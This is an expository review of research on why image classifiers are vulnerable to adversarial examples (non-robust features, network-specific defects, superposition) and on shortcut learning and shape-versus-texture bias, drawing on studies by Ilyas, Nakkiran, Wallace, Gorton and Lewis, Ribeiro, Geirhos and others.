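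Five architectures is a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. The link is more convincing because Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and found that networks cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this dataset falls on the same trend line as the other results.

Nakkiran's examples also show that some attacks exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that such bugs exist. They claim that fixing them would not be enough, because a network that relies on useful but fragile features would remain vulnerable.

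### Two ways to measure a small change

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task that is simple enough for exact results. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Fitting μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, meaning with the values that make the data most probable, leads to the classifier

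answer = sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose a classifier uses two coordinates. The first has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its sign alone gives the right label 84.1% of the time. The second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, and the combined classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An average positive example, at (1, 0.2), scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.4 reduces the score only to 4.6, but lowering the second by the same amount reduces it to −3, which changes the predicted label to negative.

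Both changes have the same Euclidean length, but the first is 0.4 standard deviations and the second is 4, enough to move the example from the centre of one class to the centre of the other along that coordinate. The classifier's sensitivity follows the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the inputs normally vary in its direction. The adversary's limit, however, is in Euclidean distance. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is small in Euclidean distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

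Ilyas and colleagues proved that the damage depends on this mismatch. They consider an adversary who pays a penalty for larger changes, at a rate C. For d uncorrelated coordinates with variances σ₁ to σ_d, the extra loss that the adversary causes is

Σ (C·σ_i/(C·σ_i − 1))² − d.

If C is 10 and two coordinates each have variance 1, this is 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, with the same total, it is 3.12. For a fixed total, the loss is lowest when all the variances are equal, because the two measures then agree up to a constant factor.

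Adversarial training in this model leaves the learned mean unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the adversary becomes stronger. The proof uses a slightly simplified adversary, and the simplification becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. Setting λ to 10 in the two-coordinate example raises the variance that the classifier assigns to the second coordinate from 0.01 to 0.137, and the one for the first from 1 to 1.19. The second coordinate's weight drops from 20 times the first's to about 1.7 times. The classifier treats the fragile coordinate as noisier than it is, and so gives up some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

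People choose Euclidean distance as a rough measure of which changes they would fail to notice. Nothing in the labelled examples favours this measure over others, so standard training does not take it into account. This can matter even when a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, in which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss still produces an accurate but fragile classifier, because the fragile classifier also uses a predictive second coordinate that the robust one ignores.

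## Do those patterns belong to the data or to the model?

Engstrom and colleagues take the success of the relabelling experiments as evidence that small changes can fool a classifier through predictive features, not only through mistakes that better training would remove. Other researchers have questioned how far this argument goes. Some built attacks that exploit mistakes instead of predictive features, some explained the relabelling results as one network copying another, and some traced the vulnerability to the way networks store features.

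### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

The standard way to make an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes an image in many small steps, each making the network more confident in the target class, while keeping the total change within a limit. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out that these steps are likely to add real features of the target class. For example, changing an image of a dog so that the network classifies it as a plane may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

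To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for changes that minimise

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y).

Here L is the log-loss, f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class and the f_i are the ten other networks. The first term is low when f predicts t, and the second is low when the other networks still predict y. The search therefore favours changes that fool only f.

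Nakkiran then tested whether these examples fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the experiment with permuted labels. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered images assigned an ordinary photograph to its true class and how often to the next class.

| Attack and limit | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | True class after retraining | Next class after retraining |
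|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean limit | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean limit | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. It only learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. So some adversarial examples are defects of one network, and they are easy to find if you look for them.

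In Ilyas and colleagues' version of the experiment, the network's answers matched the invisible pattern more than twice as often as the visible object. But in the PGD results with Nakkiran's per-pixel limit, the answers matched the visible object more often. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, and Nakkiran's Euclidean limit was five times as large, so which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on details of the set-up.

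*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports another difference between the two kinds of attack, which appears when the adversarial images undergo the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. A feature that really indicates cats should survive a slight crop, since the network has learned to recognise cats in cropped pictures.

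The same paper scores each adversarial example by how much it changes the answers of four copies of the network trained from different seeds. When the attack was weak, a sizeable share of successful examples hardly affected the copies, but beyond a certain strength, most affected them a great deal. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, protected specifically against the examples that did not affect the copies. This supports the view that some weaknesses come from the data and others from the model. However, networks with the same architecture and training could also share a defect, which the score would count as a feature of the data.

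### Fragile networks on simple data

Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no obviously fragile direction. Every image is either all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, the noise is at most 0.1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

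The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran argues that it first learned the correct boundary and then had to fit the wrong labels by giving different answers to nearly identical images. The network lost its robustness only when the data had both pixel noise and wrong labels. Similarly, in Puli and colleagues' linear task, a classifier used noise to memorise the exceptions.

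Engstrom and colleagues accept that this network's fragility is a defect, and cite earlier proofs that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They add that standard networks trained on black and white squares are not fragile when there is no label noise or overfitting, so the dataset matters even here. They also say they never claimed that the dataset is the only cause. A fragile feature might be predictive in the data even if only certain architectures can learn it.

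Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that has the same value on every input the data distribution can produce, but a different value a tiny distance away. This function counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although it adds no information to the first. Every dataset, including the black and white squares, therefore has non-robust features under this definition. The evidence that photographs contain predictive but fragile patterns has to come from the experiments, in which separately trained networks learned to use the same patterns.

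Nakkiran concludes from those experiments that someone who can make invisible changes to every training image could make the network learn the wrong classes while leaving all the labels correct. Going by Ilyas and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, a network trained on such images would give the shifted class for 43.7% of ordinary photographs.

### Learning from wrong labels on unaltered images

The relabelling experiments might also work on unaltered images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

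In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, then had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91.04% of the handwritten digits in the test set. Adjusting the brightness and contrast statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits raised this to 94.5%.

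Wallace explains the result as distillation, in which one model learns what another has learned by training on its outputs. The labels look wrong to people, but they follow the first network's decision rule, so they contain information about that rule. On this reading, the relabelled adversarial examples are one more set of inputs labelled by a trained network, and the second network could succeed even if the small changes contained nothing special.

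Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network can't be copying weights, because their experiments also worked when the two networks had different architectures. It must be copying features, and that helps on new photographs only if those features predict the label. In Wallace's first experiment, for example, the half-trained network may have learned that a green background indicates a frog. It would label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network would learn from this mistake that green indicates frogs. That rule is right often enough to help on the test set.

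Nakkiran's examples are the best evidence against copying as a complete explanation. As in the original experiment, their labels match the first network's answers, yet the new network did not reproduce the first one's behaviour on ordinary photographs. To reproduce that behaviour, the new network therefore also needs inputs that contain the features on which the first network's correct answers depend.

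Wallace also gives a small example with nothing general to learn. A network memorised random labels for 32 points in a square, and a second network, trained only on adversarial versions of these points, gave the original label for 23 of them. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the second network probably copied part of the first network's arbitrary boundary. This doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because the test used the 32 points the first network had memorised, not new ones. But it shows that a network can learn from adversarial examples without learning anything about the world, so accuracy on new data is essential to the argument.

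### Usefulness under other training methods

In the experiments so far, one network trained on labels provided the features and another network trained on labels used them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help when the training method is different. They tested this with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels:

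- contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, and different outputs for different pictures
- masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture
- diffusion trains it to remove random noise from a picture.

Following Ilyas and colleagues, the researchers built a "robust" and a non-robust version of each dataset. They trained a network on each version with each method, fitted a linear classifier to what the network had learned, and tested it on ordinary images. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. They used the lowest ratio across the four methods, which included ordinary training with labels, to measure whether a feature is useful in general.

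On CIFAR-10, this worst-case ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. If a method reaches 80% accuracy with the original CIFAR-10 images, a ratio of 0.307 means about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that belong to a training method, not real features of the images.

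Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The separation is not complete, though. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced a contrastively trained network's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, reduced accuracy to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

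Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from the self-supervised networks. When another network was trained on patterns from a contrastive network, it reached 60.02% accuracy with contrastive training but only 18.71% with ordinary supervised training. Patterns from the other two methods also worked best under the method that had produced them, though less well than the contrastive patterns did. So networks trained without labels have fragile features of their own.

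Whether this is the right test depends on what "real" means. Li and colleagues defend it by comparing non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. The mark is useful for classification only because someone added it. The comparison is weak here because networks that learned from the relabelled images later classified ordinary, unaltered photographs, where a backdoor would not have helped.

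The experiment shows that non-robust features are much less available to self-supervised methods, but it does not show that they fail to predict the label. A pattern's correlation with the label is a fact about the images and labels, and does not depend on how a network is trained. A method that learns without labels can miss a predictive pattern because nothing in its objective favours that pattern. Contrastive learning tends to discard whatever its random crops and colour changes destroy. When a network learns to fill in missing patches of a non-robust image, information about the visible object is useful, but the faint pattern that matches the label is of little help.

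Taking the lowest ratio also makes the result depend on which methods are in the list, because a feature counts as useless if even one method doesn't use it. The test is more informative for someone who wants a feature to carry over to many tasks, and robust features clearly did better by that standard.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether the "robust" dataset makes networks robust. They used AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD. A network trained on the "robust" CIFAR-10 images with ordinary supervised learning still classified 18.93% of test images correctly after changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. Ilyas and colleagues found 21.85% with PGD, so their result largely holds for supervised training, but it did not extend to the other methods. Under a per-pixel limit, the lowest accuracy across the four methods was 0.23% with images derived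 from a supervised network and 1.16% with images derived from a contrastive one. Changing the data is therefore not enough to make every kind of network robust, and Li and colleagues conclude that part of the vulnerability comes from the models.

### Superposition

One proposal is that the patterns may come from superposition, in which a layer of the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, which define a point in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and the network can compute the feature's strength from how far the point lies in that direction. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so such a layer can represent 100 features only by using directions that partly overlap.

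If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the reading for feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i·(v_i·v_j),

where the sum covers all the other features. The sum is the interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels what remains.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 others. If an ordinary input contains two of the others at a strength of 1, they add 0.2 to the feature's reading, which a bias of −0.3 suppresses. An attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which overcomes the bias. The network then responds as if the feature were present, although no single change was large. The attacker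 can repeat this at every layer, since false readings in one layer are inputs to the next. Because the changes involve many unrelated features, the result looks like noise to people.

A toy model used to test the idea compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. If the hidden layer represented every feature equally strongly and spread their directions evenly, the squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, would add up to 100/20 = 5. A change of length ε in the input could then shift that feature's reading by up to √5·ε, or about 2.2ε. If each feature had its own dimension, the same change could shift the reading by at most ε.

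How much superposition a trained toy model uses depends on how often the features are zero. When features are rarely active together, overlap adds little error, so the model represents more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, ranging from one in which every feature was always active to one in which each was active 10% of the time. They attacked each model by changing its inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs.

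Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension, and features in an ordinary model overlapped about twice as much on average as those in a robust one. Some robust models resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter too. The toy model has no labels and only reconstructs its input, so these results concern reconstruction errors, not wrong classifications.

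### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can list the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rebuild a layer's output by combining a few directions from a long learned list. This should be harder when the layer packs more features together. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with three that were adversarially trained against attacks of increasing strength. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the more robust networks more accurately.

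Adversarial examples also activated more of the autoencoder's directions than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. In earlier stages, PGD raised the number by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

These results fit both the superposition account and Ilyas and colleagues' account. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. A network that uses fewer features has fewer to represent in each layer, so an autoencoder would reconstruct the layer more easily, even if overlap had never caused the vulnerability. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the superposition in a real network, keep everything else the same, and see whether its robustness changed. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this, so they could not test whether superposition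 makes ResNet-18 vulnerable or estimate how much it contributes.

They suggest that the relabelling experiments work because adversarial changes contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not test this, and it also assumes that these combinations fool the first network for reasons beyond how that network happened to arrange its directions. Otherwise, a second network with a different arrangement could learn nothing from them about ordinary cats.

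There is some evidence that networks trained on similar data can share a defect. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks, with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, to say which class had the most evidence in its favour. They varied the correlations in the input and found that these influence how a network arranges its features. As the arrangements of two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Since an attack can transfer because of a shared defect, its transfer is weaker evidence that it uses a predictive feature.

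Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most effective attack from the network's weights and compared it with the attack PGD found. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. This match is not very impressive, because the best attack on any linear classifier follows from its weights, with or without superposition. It is more informative that the experimenters could use the rule that generated the labels to calculate the correct answer after each attack. They counted only attacks that left this answer unchanged, so in these cases the network was wrong by that rule.

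They then placed a narrow layer before the final classification step of vision transformers, which are transformer networks for images, and found attacks with the structure their theory predicts. This is only part of the missing experiment, because a narrow layer can also change which features reach the final step, so it doesn't vary superposition alone.

### Readable neurons

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to things that seem unrelated. Two works from late 2026 argue that most neurons are easier to understand than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two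 related jobs. The exact share depends on how one decides whether a neuron has one job or two.

Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. With less capacity, its neurons cover broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

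In the second work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron in a language model adds to the output. Earlier research had mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

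Neither finding measures how easily an attacker can fool a network. Both also concern individual neurons, whereas interference arises between directions, which can overlap even if every neuron responds to only one feature. As Stevinson and colleagues note, ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons.

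Interference could also occur in weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of a language model's neuron activations, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So weak activations matter little on ordinary text. But an attack of the kind Gorton and Lewis describe would make many weak effects add up, which ordinary text rarely does. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 open models and reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

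### Where the accounts differ

The accounts lead to different expectations about several experiments.

| Experiment | Predictive features in the data | Defects of one network | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the attack on a separately trained network | Usually works | Fails | Works if both networks arrange their features similarly |
| Train a new network on relabelled attacks | It learns the real classes | It learns only the visible objects with their wrong labels | It learns the real classes if the interfering features are useful to it too |
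| Remove fragile, predictive patterns from the data | Networks become more robust | Little change | Networks become more robust only if they then pack fewer features together |
| Give each layer more dimensions but keep the same features | Little change | No clear expectation | Networks become more robust |

Li and colleagues' account also implies that attacks should transfer between architectures but not between training methods. If a network's fragile features came from the data alone, the training method should matter less than Li and colleagues found. Nakkiran's result shows that Wallace's account is incomplete. If it were complete, training a new network on any images labelled by a trained network would make the new one behave like the trained one.

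Neither predictive features nor superposition is necessary for a network to be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues' two-coordinate classifier has no superposition, because each feature has its own dimension, but a small change to the more predictive coordinate still flips its answer. Nakkiran's black and white squares have no fragile pattern that helps on new images, but the network trained on them was still fragile. Stevinson and colleagues also describe superposition as a sufficient but not a necessary cause. The disagreement is therefore about how much each cause contributes in networks trained on photographs.

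The last row of the table is the most useful for settling this because it is the only one where the data and superposition accounts clearly conflict. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 offer a related comparison, since they learned from the same data and are no larger than the original. If their neurons are readable because features overlap less, Gorton and Lewis's account implies that the retrained versions should be harder to fool. If Cammarata is right that superposition was never the problem in InceptionV1, something else must explain any adversarial examples that fool the original.

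## How do the features models use compare with the ones people use?

A high test score doesn't show that a classifier uses the features people would use. The higher-scoring of two classifiers can even be the one that has learned less about the subject. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". They then trained a cleaned version without many of the features that would not carry over to other texts, which they had removed by hand. On held-out posts, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages on the same subjects, the original fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing, while the cleaned version reached 69.0%.

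The original classifier had learned a lot from the format of the posts. The word "Posting", which occurs in message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The names of frequent posters also indicated the class. The held-out posts came from the same discussion groups and had the same headers and names, just as X-rays from the same hospitals showed the same metal tokens.

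### Explaining single predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the problem with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). This method needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It removes parts of an input and records how the output changes. The parts are words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
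2. Run the classifier on each copy z and record the probability f(z) that it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear function g of which parts are present, using only a few parts, so that the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.

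LIME's explanation consists of the coefficients of g. Suppose a classifier gives "atheism" a probability of 0.90 for a post that contains "Posting" and "God", 0.85 with "God" removed, 0.30 with "Posting" removed and 0.25 with both removed. The function g = 0.25 + 0.60·(Posting) + 0.05·(God) fits all four values, so LIME would attribute the answer almost entirely to "Posting".

Removing several parts at once matters when features are redundant. Suppose the probability is 0.9 when at least one of two words is present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing one word from a text that contains both changes nothing, so both words look irrelevant. A linear fit to all four combinations of keeping or removing each word, weighted equally, gives each word a coefficient of 0.4. For this reason, a rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on decision trees. On classifiers that used at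 most ten words for any prediction, LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, including one wolf it called a husky and one husky it called a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

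The students could recognise this shortcut as soon as they saw it. LIME is less suited to features that have no particular place in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no list of patches can explain. The faint patterns in the relabelling experiments would cause the same problem. If such a pattern lay over a cat, LIME would highlight the cat, and a person would probably conclude that the network had recognised the animal. A linear function can also be a poor summary of a classifier that responds to combinations of parts. An explanation that holds near one input may not hold for others.

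### Confirming an explanation by editing the input

An explanation of this kind is a hypothesis about the classifier, and researchers can test it by changing the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's involuntary cues. The classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small image patches, had done very well on the test images.

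The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output to divide the classifier's score among the pixels. For some horse pictures, it assigned most of the score to the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of that class. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network tested on the same horse pictures gave almost the same scores with and without the tag.

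These edits are stronger evidence than the relevance map because they show that the tag changes the answer, but they don't show how often the classifier depends on it. To find that out, Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the relevance maps for all the horse pictures into clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in some pictures, on hurdles and other riding equipment in others, and on the tag in two further clusters, one for upright and one for wide pictures.

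The clustering also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers had already looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

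### A fake-news benchmark with 99% accuracy

The header word and the source tag were small defects that someone could remove. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a case in which nearly everything in the data reveals the label. A widely used collection of "fake and real news" contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A linear classifier using counts of words and word pairs reached 99.1% accuracy on it.

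The articles have a subject field, and no subject appears in both real and fake articles. A classifier given only this field got every test article right. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. 19.4% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

Verma removed all of this and measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that are flagged). For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the remaining single words whose weights were largest in size. F1 was still 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000.

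The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "image" and "getty", which are typical of web pages. None of them has much to do with whether a story is true. Verma describes the classifier's shortcut as a register rather than any single word. A list of the ten most important words, such as LIME produces, would be accurate for this classifier but would wrongly suggest that removing those words could solve the problem. However, the deletion test measures how much predictive information is left in the data without certain words, not how much the original classifier relied on them.

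A more capable model did not generalize better to new subjects. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and tested both it and the best linear model on articles about subjects that were not in the training data. Average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the linear model and from 1.0000 to 0.8711 for DistilBERT. The usual test on held-out articles about the training subjects did not reveal this problem, since DistilBERT's F1 there was 0.9995. Splitting the articles by date did not reveal it either, because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

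Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of 1,267 political statements rated by fact-checkers. Given one false and one true statement chosen at random, the models gave the false one a higher "fake" score 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. All the models were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". They may have done poorly partly because LIAR's statements are short, averaging 18 words compared with 415 for the articles.

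Verma explains that the collection has no publisher with both true and false articles, so no training objective computed on it could distinguish a rule about truth from a rule about style. This resembles the tie between the cow and the grass, except that here style probably predicts the labels better than truth does. The labels record who published an article, so even an excellent judge of truth would disagree with some of them, and a model that recognised the publisher would have a lower loss.

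### Shape against texture

In these examples, a person can say which features are legitimate. For ordinary photographs, researchers need a way to compare models with people directly. The best-known method is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and other researchers introduced in 2019. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a different class, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The benchmark has 1,280 of these images in 16 broad categories. Its score is

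shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. All other answers are left out. People score about 0.96, while ResNet-50 scores about 0.23. Many researchers took this to mean that convolutional networks prefer texture and people prefer shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the method:

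- The "texture" often carries colour and pieces of outline from its source picture, so an answer that matches it may not be based on texture.
- Style transfer covers the whole picture, background included, with the texture, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence across the image therefore gets more of it for the texture class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each kind of object, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

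*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out a further weakness in the formula. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, their ordinary accuracy fell but their shape bias on the old test rose. Separate measurements showed that the networks had become worse at recognising both cues.

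The test also limits the answers to preselected classes. When the convolutional networks in the study could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their first answer matched the shape in 4% of the images on average, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. With only the preselected classes, it matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. For the same networks and images, the shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 with all the classes and 0.40 with the preselected ones.

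Kim and colleagues built a new test from objects with either a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, or a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. The test shows each cue separately and scores how high the network ranks the correct class among all classes. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one. Like the old figure, the new one depends on how the test was built. The researchers picked classes whose cues both people and networks could recognise, and other classes could have given a different balance.

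### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a suppression test, which weakens one feature and measures how much accuracy a classifier keeps. They showed 800 photographs from 16 categories to 12 networks and to 20 people, who saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of a paw. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

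| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

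The older ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depended mainly on local shape and had no built-in bias towards texture. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, so training caused much of the older model's weakness. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% on the same test despite more modern training. CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions instead of class labels, matched people most closely.

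The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Even a network that depended equally on both would have lost more accuracy from the shuffling. The better argument against a texture bias is that shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so the older ResNet-50 should have kept far more than 28% of its accuracy if texture had been enough.

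Comparing people with networks is safer because both saw the same altered pictures. But shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles, which may lower a network's accuracy more than a person's. Burgert and colleagues add that some newer training recipes cover up or mix parts of images. This could help a network classify shuffled images without making it use shape as people do.

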